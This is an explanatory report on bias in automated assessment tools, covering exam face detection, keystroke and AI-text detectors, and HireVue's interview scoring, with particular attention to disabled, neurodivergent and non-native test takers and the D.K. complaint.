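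BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) seems to be the most detailed public result for a "no face" flag. HackerRank's system takes webcam pictures of job candidates during a skills test and flags a candidate if 90 percent of the pictures contain no face. The audit tables list 28,000 samples. The share not flagged was 1.000, to three decimal places, for both sexes and every racial group. This is encouraging for race and sex, but HackerRank ran the test itself, and BABL AI cautioned that the amount and quality of the images were limited. HackerRank also described drawing 100 images per category, which is hard to reconcile with 28,000 samples. The test did not cover disability.

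The images came from FairFace, a public collection. Moussi and colleagues note that its pictures are tightly cropped around a single face. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* rejects FairFace as a test of Proctorio's detector because none of the pictures came from a webcam and some show children or cartoons. The objection is reasonable, and it also weakens HackerRank's clean result. Proctorio says its auditors "found no measurable bias", but it shares the audit reports only with current and prospective customers.

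False flags depend on the rule for raising them as well as on the detector. HackerRank's system also flags a candidate if it finds two faces in just one picture. If it wrongly found a second face in 1 percent of pictures, at random, a candidate photographed 60 times would have about a 45 percent chance of being falsely flagged.

Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 cover other software, and they disagree about whether it misses more Black faces. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) ran FaceReader 9.1, a commercial program for analyzing expressions, on 10,710 computer-generated portraits. It found no face in 11.4 percent of the Black portraits and 1.0 percent of the White ones. Moussi and colleagues trained a detector on photos of events such as parades and sports, in which about 71 percent of the faces were White. Across their experiments, it found roughly 84 to 87 percent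 of Black faces and 89 to 92 percent of other faces. Its results on Black faces were worst when the training left them out. But *FairDeFace* (2025) reports that the best of five existing detectors found nearly 100 percent of faces in every collection, with no detectable bias. A detector can therefore avoid a racial gap, at least on photos, but a buyer can't assume that a vendor's detector does.

### Disability and the camera

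Researchers have tested facial analysis tools much less across disabilities than across skin tones. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial tools on 200 photos of people with Down syndrome and 200 of other people. One was Amazon's Rekognition, which Honorlock has used to detect faces. Both tools correctly identified the sex of 85 percent of men and boys with Down syndrome, compared with 94 and 97 percent of other men and boys, and they more often mistook adults with Down syndrome for children. The researchers did not measure whether the tools detected the faces.

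A pained expression can keep software from detecting a face. In tests by Taati and colleagues, FaceReader found no face in 12.4 percent of the portraits showing pain, compared with 1.2 percent of the neutral ones. For Black faces in pain, the figure was 29.9 percent. The portraits were artificial, and real students with chronic pain may grimace less.

The evidence on people with facial differences, such as scars, paralysis or an unusual jaw, comes mostly from their own reports. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) surveyed 60 of them. Of those who had tried each technology, 12 percent said automatic passport gates had never worked for them, and 14 percent said the same of face checks in banking apps. Some described photo booths that treated a drooping or swollen eye as closed. The survey did not cover exams and had no comparison group,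 and participants often couldn't tell why the technology had failed. One plausible cause appears in *FaceKit* (2026), which describes software for measuring faces in rare diseases and warns that programs trained on typical faces may put points such as the corners of the mouth where a typical face would have them.

Nystagmus, a condition in which the eyes move involuntarily, is more likely to disrupt gaze tracking than face detection. Shih and colleagues expect gaze-tracking software to need calibration, which usually requires a person to look steadily at a series of points. People with nystagmus may be unable to do that. No published test of an exam monitor seems to have included them.

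Assistive devices cause different kinds of problems. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a press report of a student whom the software ejected from a test for using a zoom tool, an error unrelated to the camera. *WheelPose* (2024) reports that programs that track the whole body work well on wheelchair users who face the camera but often fail when they turn away. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) reports that the head was among the hardest parts of a wheelchair user to locate, along with the knees and ankles. A student facing a laptop should mostly avoid these tracking problems, but a room camera at an angle could cause them.

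There seem to be no measurements of face detection for students who take exams lying down. The closest evidence is from *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, which used a version of FaceReader for babies. That program can find a face but fail to analyze it if the head tilts or turns more than 30 degrees or if something covers over a quarter of the face. A student lying on one side in front of an upright laptop exceeds that angle, and a breathing mask could cover that much of the face. Exam software may have other limits, which its vendor should be able to state.

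### Checks before an exam

Before signing a contract, a college can ask the vendor whether the program only detects faces or also recognizes them, which version the company tested, and on what pictures. It should also ask for the full audit report and for each group's error rates on webcam recordings. An accessibility audit is not a substitute, because it could show that a blind student can operate the program without testing whether the program detects her face. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that Proctorio was hiring a nonprofit to conduct an accessibility audit every six months.

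The college can then run its own trial, in which volunteers sit a full-length mock exam without cheating, under the settings it plans to use. Any "missing from frame" flag on someone who is present is an error. The volunteers should repeat part of the exam with a window behind them and a lamp to one side. Columbus State Community College's *Respondus Monitor Flagging Equity Concerns* lists skin tone, facial coverings and the room as sources of mistaken flags, so the volunteers should include people with darker skin and people who wear headscarves or masks. The college should also pay people with facial differences, involuntary movements or assistive devices to take part, and let those who normally work lying down do so. A few testers can reveal a gross failure but can't establish an error rate. The college should look at the share of time each person's face was detected, since an average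 can hide someone whose face was never detected. If the program checks identity, a second volunteer should try to take over halfway through.

Every student should also get a practice session on their own computer, in the room where they will take the exam. If the software loses someone's face, staff can switch off face detection for that student or arrange a live proctor, without asking for a diagnosis. If an identity check fails, a person should review it, and the software should never lock the student out. Burgess and colleagues consider checks by people significantly fairer than automated ones.

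After the first real exam, someone should watch a sample of the recordings with low face detection, whatever their priority score. If the student is visible while the software reports a missing face, the college should delete the flag and count the error. The college should repeat the trial whenever the vendor updates the detector.

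## Treating writing style or typing rhythm as evidence of cheating

Even a camera that detects every face can't show whether a student came up with an answer or copied it from a phone out of view. Some examiners therefore analyze how the student typed, and many teachers run finished work through software that estimates whether an AI wrote it. By 2024, two-thirds of American teachers regularly used such software, according to a survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026).

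### How a copy-typing detector works

Duolingo disables copying and pasting in its English test, so a test taker who wants to use an answer from ChatGPT has to type it in by hand. This copy-typing tends to look different from composing. In an experiment reported in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), online workers who composed essays paused more before words and sentences, and inserted, deleted and revised more, than workers who copied finished essays.

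Duolingo's detector, which Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) describe in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, examines a five-minute writing task. The software logs when each key goes down and comes up. It then replaces the letters with a label for whether each keystroke added text, deleted it, moved the cursor or did something else. For each keystroke, it calculates how long the key stayed down and the time since the previous keystroke. It also counts pauses of various lengths, from a fifth of a second to more than three seconds. A neural network turns these measurements into a score, and recordings that score above the threshold go to a proctor.

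The developers used 12,000 responses that proctors had judged to be copied and 126,000 from test takers whom proctors had cleared. When they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of honest responses, the network caught 41 percent of the copied ones. Both figures depend on the proctors' judgments being correct. Crossley and colleagues' model was 99 percent accurate, but the researchers had asked participants to copy, so nobody had a reason to disguise the copying.

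### People who type differently

Niu and colleagues compared how often the detector cleared honest test takers from seven regions. It flagged 0.23 percent of those from Northern America and 2.79 percent of those from Eastern Asia, which made an honest East Asian test taker about 12 times as likely to be flagged. The developers call the differences small, which is fair only as a description of the shares cleared, 99.8 and 97.2 percent. Some of the gap could come from people who were counted as honest because the proctors didn't notice them copying.

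*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a measure that should be less likely to penalize slow typists. It compares the length of each pause with the difficulty of the text that follows. People who are composing pause longer before difficult passages, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55, while people who are copying show a correlation below 0.15. A slow typist who is composing should still show the higher correlation.

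Condrey, who works for Writerslogic, also lists people whom the measure may misjudge. Motor impairments make typing slow and uneven. Someone who types with eye movements or a single switch produces timings that partly reflect the device. Screen readers change how blind people compose and move around a text, and second-language writers may pause to find words even when they are copying. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing.

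Other habits could mislead a detector in either direction. A one-handed typist takes longer to move between keys that other people press almost together. Word prediction, which offers to complete a word after a few letters, replaces several keystrokes with a pause and one selection. A writer with dyslexia may go back often to fix spelling, which should make the typing look more like composing and so offer some protection against a false flag. The hardest case is a student who dictates a draft and then types out a clean copy, because the detector could correctly recognize transcription even though the words are the student's own.

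Neither Niu and colleagues nor Condrey reports an error rate for disabled typists. The Duolingo developers also left out responses with nonstandard key codes, which may have excluded some people who use assistive software. Condrey cites one encouraging study of large-scale writing tests, in which Jiang and colleagues found negligible differences between demographic groups apart from small gender effects.

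Comparing people with their own earlier typing might be fairer than comparing them with a crowd. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) reports a study of 3,110 people who each wrote two essays for a high-stakes test. The typical time between keystrokes within a word correlated at 0.95 across the two essays, so typing speed is a fairly stable personal trait. But *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* found that students' keystroke patterns varied systematically with the type of coursework, so a baseline from coursework may not fit a timed exam.

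### How an AI-text detector works

An AI-text detector examines only the finished text. Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of writing. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The detector takes the probabilities of the words that the writer actually used and combines them:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

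Suppose a student writes that someone "washed the dishes", and the model gives those three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the student had written "washed the trombone" instead, and the model gave "trombone" a probability of 1/256, the perplexity would be 16. These probabilities are invented, and real detectors work on much longer passages.

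Language models tend to choose likely words, which gives their text low perplexity, so a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Hao and Fauss, who work for the testing organization ETS, tried this on 2,000 essays from a high-stakes test and 400 that ChatGPT had written on the same two topics. The threshold alone separated the two sets almost perfectly. The essays averaged 400 to 600 words, but below about 100 words the two kinds were hard to tell apart.

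Perplexity detectors flag predictable writing, unlike gaze monitors, which flag unusual behavior. This puts at risk writers who rely on common words and standard phrases, as many people do in a second language.

Other detectors learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing rather than calculating perplexity directly. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that these, too, largely measure how typical a text is. If so, developers can't simply remove the feature that disadvantages plain writers, because the detector also uses it to recognize AI writing.

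### The 2023 finding and later tests

The best-known evidence of bias is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but almost none of the eighth graders' essays. The two sets also differed in other ways, including the writers' ages and the tasks. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to Chambers and Kelley.

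The detectors in that study are more than three years old. In newer tests, many free detectors still have the problem, but some commercial ones wrongly flag very few people.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, tested 16 detectors on student essays for bias by four characteristics, including gender, race and whether the writer was learning English. According to a summary by their employer, Pindrop, only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and characteristic showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and those effects varied in direction. The clearest pattern was that most detectors flagged English learners more often.

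*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Six detectors flagged at least 88 percent of the manuscripts, and four flagged fewer than 1 percent. The paper also tested a version of each manuscript that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered MAGE's from 17 to 8 percent, so a student who pays for help with their English can't know whether it will make a flag more or less likely. The near-zero rates don't show that those four detectors can catch AI-written text, since a detector that never flagged anything would also have a false positive rate of zero.

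Commercial detectors have done much better in recent tests. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate runs up to 0.11 percent. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, although a true false positive rate of 1.5 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, summarizes a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which free detectors mistook up to 78 percent of human text for AI text. When the auditors capped false positives at 0.5 percent, only one commercial detector could still detect AI writing.

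A detector that rarely flags human writing can miss more AI text as a result. Pangram missed up to four in five abstracts that a model called Muse-Glimmer had rewritten. A low false positive rate on scientific abstracts also does not establish the rate for hurried coursework by a student with dyslexia.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels a college counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted its less confident verdicts. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" included. A dyslexic student who accepts suggestions from a grammar checker might reasonably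 get a "mixed" label for work that breaks no rule. Before punishing students for that label, a college needs to say which writing tools it forbids.

A detector with a low error rate can still give scores that depend on more than authorship. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that GPTZero's and Pangram's scores tended to rise with the share of academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of around 0.3. Kirichenko, working with Russian texts and other scoring methods, flipped a confident verdict from machine to human by removing emphasis markers without changing any words.

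### Neurodivergent writers

No controlled study seems to have measured how often AI-text detectors wrongly flag writers confirmed to be neurodivergent. Concern about these errors rests mostly on individual accounts, such as that of an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" writing had led to a false accusation.

Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums. OpenAI's 2019 AI-text detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5 percent of those from the general forums. Shorter posts were flagged more often, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words, and the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The gap was statistically significant and amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

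The researchers suspect that the true gap is larger, because some autistic people post in general forums and some people in the autism forums aren't autistic. Mixing the groups like this would shrink a real difference, but the forums also covered different topics, which could create a difference where there was none. Lower perplexity, the obvious explanation, does not explain the gap, since posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher.

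Park and colleagues seem to have tested the same OpenAI detector, and it flagged 93 percent of their academic manuscripts. If it is the same program, its false positive rate of under 2 percent on casual posts is almost useless for predicting its rate on formal prose. The kind of assignment may affect a neurodivergent student's risk of being falsely flagged more than the difference between neurotypes that Chambers and Kelley found.

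Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, used school records that identify students with disabilities, which is a firmer basis than forum membership. They ran four free detectors on essays by these students and by other students. One detector, E5, seems to have recognized 19 percent of disabled students' essays as human, against 37 percent of other students' essays, while the reported pattern was reversed for ZipPy, at 26 and 15 percent. The paper doesn't define its measures clearly enough to turn these figures into reliable false positive rates, and it treats all disabilities as one group.

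### Evidence that can support or answer a flag

At Duolingo, a copy-typing alert prompts a proctor to look for evidence in the video. Until March 2025, according to *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), the company's guidelines listed "irregular typing patterns" as one kind of evidence, so the typing that caused the alert could also be used to confirm it. After an experiment in which proctors accepted many alerts that the company had faked, Duolingo dropped that item and added the presence of an external resource, such as a phone. It also told proctors to dismiss an alert if the video showed nothing suspicious. But the list still includes unusual body movements and irregular eye movements, which a test taker who rocks or looks away to think may show while composing an answer.

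Checking a text with a second AI detector may add no new evidence. When Chambers and Kelley tried another free tool, its scores matched the OpenAI detector's to two decimal places, perhaps because both used the same model.

Better evidence comes from how the work was produced or from what the student can do with it. Neither kind is conclusive, and an honest student may do badly on either.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Why an honest student may do badly |
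|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | The text developed in stages | Someone could have produced them afterwards | Composes mentally or by dictation |
| Version history | When each passage entered the document | A student could retype AI output slowly and revise it | Writes in another program and pastes the result |
| Oral check | The student understands the work now | A student could have studied an essay by an AI | Has a speech disability, is anxious or is using a second language |
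| Supervised writing sample | How the student writes in that setting | Who wrote the earlier work | Lacks the usual software or enough time |
| Video of a phone or notes in use | Copying, if the rules forbid using them | What the student read, if the screen is out of view | Uses the phone as an assistive or medical device |

Good results on the first three should count strongly for the student, but bad results should count much less against them. This is especially true of an oral check, since the observers in Lim and colleagues' experiment rated truthful autistic speakers as more deceptive than other people. A college can make the check fairer by giving the questions in advance, allowing written answers and asking about the choices the student made in the work.

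Exam scores have also served as evidence of AI use. In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) analyze an economics course at Brown University. The professor gave a take-home midterm and then, suspicious of the high marks, a proctored final. Among the 59 students who finished, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8 out of 100. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Others blamed the drop on anxiety or a harder final.

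Topaz and Bahl tested those explanations by asking whether students who did better on the midterm also did better on the final. If both exams had measured the same ability, the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, even allowing for stress and difficulty, but it was 0.06. Changes in individual scores ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100. Simulated classes resembled the real one only when the researchers removed nearly all of the correlation between each student's two scores.

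Cheating on the midterm would break that link, but so would a final that tested substantially different knowledge. The scores can't show which explanation is right or identify any student who cheated. A large drop is especially weak evidence against an individual student. In an earlier study that Topaz and Bahl cite, average scores were 10 to 20 points lower under webcam proctoring. The researchers thought cheating explained the difference, but that the stress of being recorded might account for some of it.

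The professor also found that many papers contained the same convoluted proof where a short one was standard, and that ChatGPT produced that proof when he gave it his questions. A student can explain a shared proof, for example by pointing to notes from a study group, and a reviewer can then check the explanation, which isn't possible with a detector's score.

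## Scoring recorded job interviews

Software that scores recorded job interviews also works mainly from words, but it first has to transcribe the applicant's speech. Applicants can lose points because the transcript is wrong. They can also lose points when it is right, because the scoring model marks down a way of answering that doesn't matter for the job.

### From a recorded answer to a score

HireVue, an American company that has hosted more than 40 million video interviews, describes its method in its *2025 Explainability Statement*. Its psychologists and the employer first analyze the job and choose which competencies to measure, such as communication or adaptability. Applicants then typically record answers to four to six questions, each designed to draw out one competency. The employer decides how long applicants can prepare and whether they can re-record an answer.

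Three programs process each answer. Rev.ai, a speech recognizer from another company, turns the audio into text. A language model that HireVue adapted from RoBERTa, an open-source model, turns the text into 768 numbers that represent what the words mean in context. A regression model then gives each number a weight and combines them into a score for the competency. HireVue trains this last model by looking for weights that keep the following sum small, roughly speaking:

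error against human ratings + penalty for overfitting + penalty for gaps between groups

Overfitting means learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new applicants. The groups are defined by gender, age, and race or ethnicity. HireVue doesn't list disability among them, so nothing in the sum seems to discourage a gap between disabled applicants and others.

The human ratings come from about 60 trained raters. Two or three of them marked each training answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert", with written examples of answers at each level. HireVue discarded answers with audio problems or too few words, and rescored or removed those on which the raters differed widely. This makes the training data more consistent, but it probably also removes a larger share of answers from people with speech disabilities or unusual ways of answering than from other people.

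The software's scores correlate with the raters' marks at 0.69 on average, so they account for a little under half of the variation in those marks (0.69² ≈ 0.48). This correlation measures agreement with raters, not job performance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the raters' marks correlated with later job performance at 0.4. If the software predicted performance only by imitating the raters, its scores would correlate with performance at about 0.28 (0.69 × 0.4).

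A developer can instead train a model on how existing employees perform. In 2021 HireVue's chief data scientist said its models aimed to correlate an applicant's interview with how they would perform in a specific role. Training on performance ties the score more closely to the work, but the model learns only from people the employer hired. If few of them stutter, the model has little evidence about how good employees who stutter answer interview questions.

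Each employer decides how to use the scores. A flow chart in HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) shows an example with three tiers. The recruiter advances applicants who score 67 percent or more and watches the interviews of those in the middle tier before deciding. For those at 33 percent or below, the recruiter watches only if there are too few applicants, and then puts them on hold or rejects them. Customers can always watch the recordings, as HireVue says, but in this example they don't have to watch the lowest-scoring ones, which are the most likely to have been scored wrongly.

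HireVue's reports compare each applicant with everyone else who completed the assessment for the same position. If the percentages in the flow chart are percentiles and the scores follow a bell curve, a median applicant who loses half a standard deviation to bad transcription falls to the 31st percentile, in the bottom tier.

### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue used to score faces as well. According to *Consumer Cases* by EPIC, an American privacy organization, the company stated that facial expressions made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score. EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission about these methods, which it called unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

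HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. In the announcement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) explained that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did, and that language analysis had improved so much that nonverbal data added little predictive power. SHRM also reported that HireVue's chief executive at the time said the visual parts weren't "worth the concern" they were causing people. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements had correlated with performance in certain customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter.

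Although these findings come from HireVue itself, they are useful evidence because the company had been selling the feature it found to be nearly worthless. Its explanation concerns average predictive power and doesn't show how many points people with facial paralysis or autistic people with flat expressions lost under the old models.

HireVue's model still used pauses and tone of voice as small factors in February 2021, after the company had dropped facial analysis. The company was reviewing those factors for bias at the time. By 2025 it said that it scored interviews only on what the candidate says, without analyzing video or tone of voice.

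HireVue now sells other products that do analyze speech. Its 2026 guide for corporate buyers describes one, AI Interviewer, that can score English proficiency from features such as fluency and pronunciation. That may be reasonable for a job that depends on spoken English, but a fluency score is likely to penalize an applicant who stutters. The guide also lists different speech recognizers for different products, so the accuracy HireVue reports for Rev.ai can't be assumed for the others.

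An employer cannot assume that another vendor's product works like HireVue's. An analyst quoted by SHRM says AI interviewers look alike from a distance but are "fundamentally different products".

### When the software gets the words wrong

Engineers measure a speech recognizer's accuracy with the word error rate, which compares its transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / number of words in the correct transcript

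A speech recognizer's error rate doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) give the example of a speaker who stuttered while saying "you're a bully". Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, wrote "your your bullet", which gets all three words wrong, so the error rate is 100 percent. When another speaker said "twenty percent environmental" and Whisper wrote "20 percent environmental", the error rate was 33 percent although the meaning hadn't changed.

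The figures below come from recent tests on people whose speech recognizers may transcribe badly, together with HireVue's own test for comparison.

| Speakers | Recognizer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who stutter, in interviews | NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 14% |
| Same | Whisper large-v3 | 16% |
| Same | Nine others | 24% to 73% |
| One hard-of-hearing man, reading aloud | Whisper base | 53%, or 27% after training on his voice |
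| Black and White home-care patients | Amazon's general recognizer | 59% on average, 39% median |
| Same | Whisper | 84% on average, 73% median |
| White, Black, Hispanic and Asian job applicants | Rev.ai | 7% to 10% |

Toyin and colleagues ran 11 recognizers on 3,430 recorded segments. The choice of recognizer mattered, since the worst made about five times as many errors as the best. The study had no comparison group of fluent speakers, so the table doesn't show how much of the error was due to stuttering.

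The researchers also point out that stuttered speech has two correct transcripts. One keeps every repetition, which a speech therapist would want, and the other gives the sentence the speaker intended. The recognizer that was best at the first kind ranked fifth at the second. For job interviews, the intended sentence is normally the right one. HireVue writes that its interview models don't consider speech patterns because they score only text, but a transcript that keeps the repetitions includes the speech pattern. An employer should ask which kind of transcript the scoring model receives.

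For deaf speakers, the recent evidence is thin but discouraging. In Wu and Jain's *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a man with severe-to-profound hearing loss read a news article aloud for ten minutes, and one of the smaller versions of Whisper got about half the words wrong. He then recorded about two minutes of short phrases containing words it had missed, and Wu and Jain retrained the recognizer on them. After four rounds, the error rate had halved. He read the same article each time, so the gain on new speech might be smaller. A job applicant has no chance to train the recognizer before the interview.

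Research also finds that speech recognizers are less accurate for some dialects and accents, though the size of the gap is uncertain. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which recognizers were less accurate for speakers of African American English than for White speakers of mainstream English. *Decoding disparities* compared recognizers on conversations between patients and nurses at home, and every one did better with White patients than with Black patients. Those conversations differ so much from recorded interviews that the error rates are a poor guide to hiring. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites research in which Whisper's accuracy for people speaking English as a second language varied with their first language.

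In HireVue's test, the speech recognizer Rev.ai had an error rate between 7 and 10 percent for applicants in all four racial and ethnic groups, while other services got 15 to 30 percent of words wrong. This suggests that a good recognizer can keep the racial gap small. But the average for Black applicants includes many who don't speak African American English in an interview, so it can hide much higher error rates for those who do. HireVue also reports that Rev.ai beat the alternatives for non-native speakers, but doesn't give the error rate. It publishes no rate for people who are deaf, stutter or have another speech disability.

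HireVue's one safeguard against failed transcription is to flag an answer for human review instead of scoring it when the software detects too little content. This should catch cases where the microphone failed or the applicant's speech produced almost no text, but it wouldn't catch a transcript of normal length with the wrong words. In the 2022 flow chart, the recruiter's next step after "insufficient data" was to issue a retake, which would make a person with a speech disability use the same speech recognizer again.

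None of these tests measured how much a transcription error lowers an applicant's score. A language model that uses context may cope with a few wrong words, and some answers contain enough repetition to be understood despite many. But at an error rate of 50 percent, the model would be scoring something the applicant didn't say.

### When the manner of answering costs points

Even with a perfect transcript, the model gives high scores to whatever the raters scored highly. On HireVue's published rating scale for communication, an expert presents a well-organized message in a logical sequence and skillfully uses "accepted communication styles", while a novice "interacts and shares information only when asked".

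An autistic applicant who takes questions literally might answer only what is asked. Asked whether she has ever dealt with a difficult customer, she might say yes, give the outcome and stop, where another applicant would tell a story. Raters can mark only what they are given, so a short, accurate answer may look like poor communication. Volunteering information may well be part of a receptionist's job, but a precise answer to the question asked may matter more for someone who reconciles accounts.

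HireVue also describes removing sentences and phrases from answers to measure how the score changes. In the adaptability model, important phrases included "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges", which are claims applicants make about themselves. An applicant who describes how he reorganized a shift when two colleagues fell ill has given better evidence of adaptability. HireVue's model may score that answer well, since it is meant to score meaning and not particular words. If it doesn't, applicants who find it awkward or dishonest to praise themselves might lose points.

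HireVue acknowledges the objection that its software might miss exceptional candidates whose answers differ radically from most. It replies that human interviewers might not have chosen them either, and that applicants answer several questions and may play games that test other abilities. The comparison with people is fair, since the people who watched videos in the study by Lim and colleagues rated truthful autistic speakers as more deceptive than others. Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, quoted by the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, said that employers routinely turn down well-qualified autistic people over things like eye contact and small talk.

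A score computed from text could help some autistic applicants, because the model never receives their gaze, posture or tone. How much it helps depends partly on the raters. If they watched the videos and marked people down for their manner, a model trained on those marks could learn to penalize wording that tends to go with that manner, and so carry over some of the bias.

HireVue lets applicants opt out of automated scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers on the same scale. This helps an applicant whose speech the software transcribes badly, if the recruiter can understand the recording. It might hurt an autistic applicant with clear speech, because the recruiter can see his behavior. Neither applicant is likely to know in advance which option is safer. In Lim and colleagues' study, the gap in perceived deception shrank when observers learned that a speaker might be autistic. A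 recruiter may therefore judge an autistic applicant more fairly if he discloses his autism, though disclosure carries its own risk.

In October 2026 the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate filed a complaint with California's Civil Rights Department about Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. Whether the allegations are right may depend partly on the job, because recognizing emotions plausibly matters much more to a counselor than to a database administrator.

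### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The best-known American case about video interviews and disability involves both an applicant's need for captions and the way she spoke. The applicant, D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. On March 19, 2025, civil rights groups filed a complaint on her behalf against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Unless another source is named, the details that follow are allegations from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*.

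D.K. worked for Intuit each tax season from late 2019 and earned a bonus every year. In her first year, software that checked whether employees were following their phone scripts gave her a low score because it didn't recognize all her words. Customers who had spoken to her gave her good ratings, but Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of correcting the measure. She later became a team lead, supporting about 400 tax associates. In 2023 she told the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

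In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager at Intuit, which invited her to a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. She asked for live captioning by a trained human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but when she started the interview there was no such option. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. Her own account in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025) differs slightly, describing subtitles as missing from some of the content.

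Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email in September advised her to answer more briefly and directly, to vary her manner to suit her audience, and to "practice active listening". She believed that HireVue's automated analysis had produced the advice because of the email's return address and generic wording. The advice resembles HireVue's published scale for communication, on which concise messages tailored to the audience score higher. But the same wording is common in career advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

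Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption about the technology and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". An Intuit spokesperson said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

Records could settle the dispute over whether software scored D.K. The complaint relies on what HireVue's platform can do and describes its transcripts as "likely very inaccurate" for speakers like her, but it doesn't include her transcript or a score. It cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which several speech recognizers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If HireVue's statement is correct, that study has no bearing on why she was rejected. The allegation about captions would remain, because she would have had trouble following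 the questions whether software or a person judged her answers. It would also remain unclear whether a person marked her down for a communication style related to her deafness.

The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the two agencies investigate before deciding whether there is cause to find discrimination. They can then try to bring about a settlement. D.K. could also sue after receiving a notice of her right to do so. Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and no finding or settlement seems to have become public.

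### Specifying a score that an employer can defend

An employer that wants to score interviews should be able to explain why each thing it scores matters for the job. The explanation starts with the job analysis, whose quality depends on its sources. HireVue now offers a tool that recommends assessment content from the job description and from O*NET, an American database of occupations. This is quick, but job descriptions often ask for "excellent communication skills" whatever the work. For a better analysis, the employer would list the tasks that people in the job actually do and ask them, including any disabled employees, how they do them. D.K. answered colleagues' questions largely by text message, which a generic description of a manager's job might have left out.

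The employer can then go through the features one at a time. The table gives examples of how the answer changes with the job.

| Feature | Where it may be relevant | Who may lose points where it isn't | Another way to show the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, fast speech | Live interpreting | People who stutter or use a speech device | Written answers, or no time limit |
| Pronunciation | Phone work, if customers can't otherwise understand | Deaf speakers and people with regional or foreign accents | A trial call with a listener |
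| Volunteering information | Reception and sales | Autistic people who answer literally | Follow-up questions that ask for detail |
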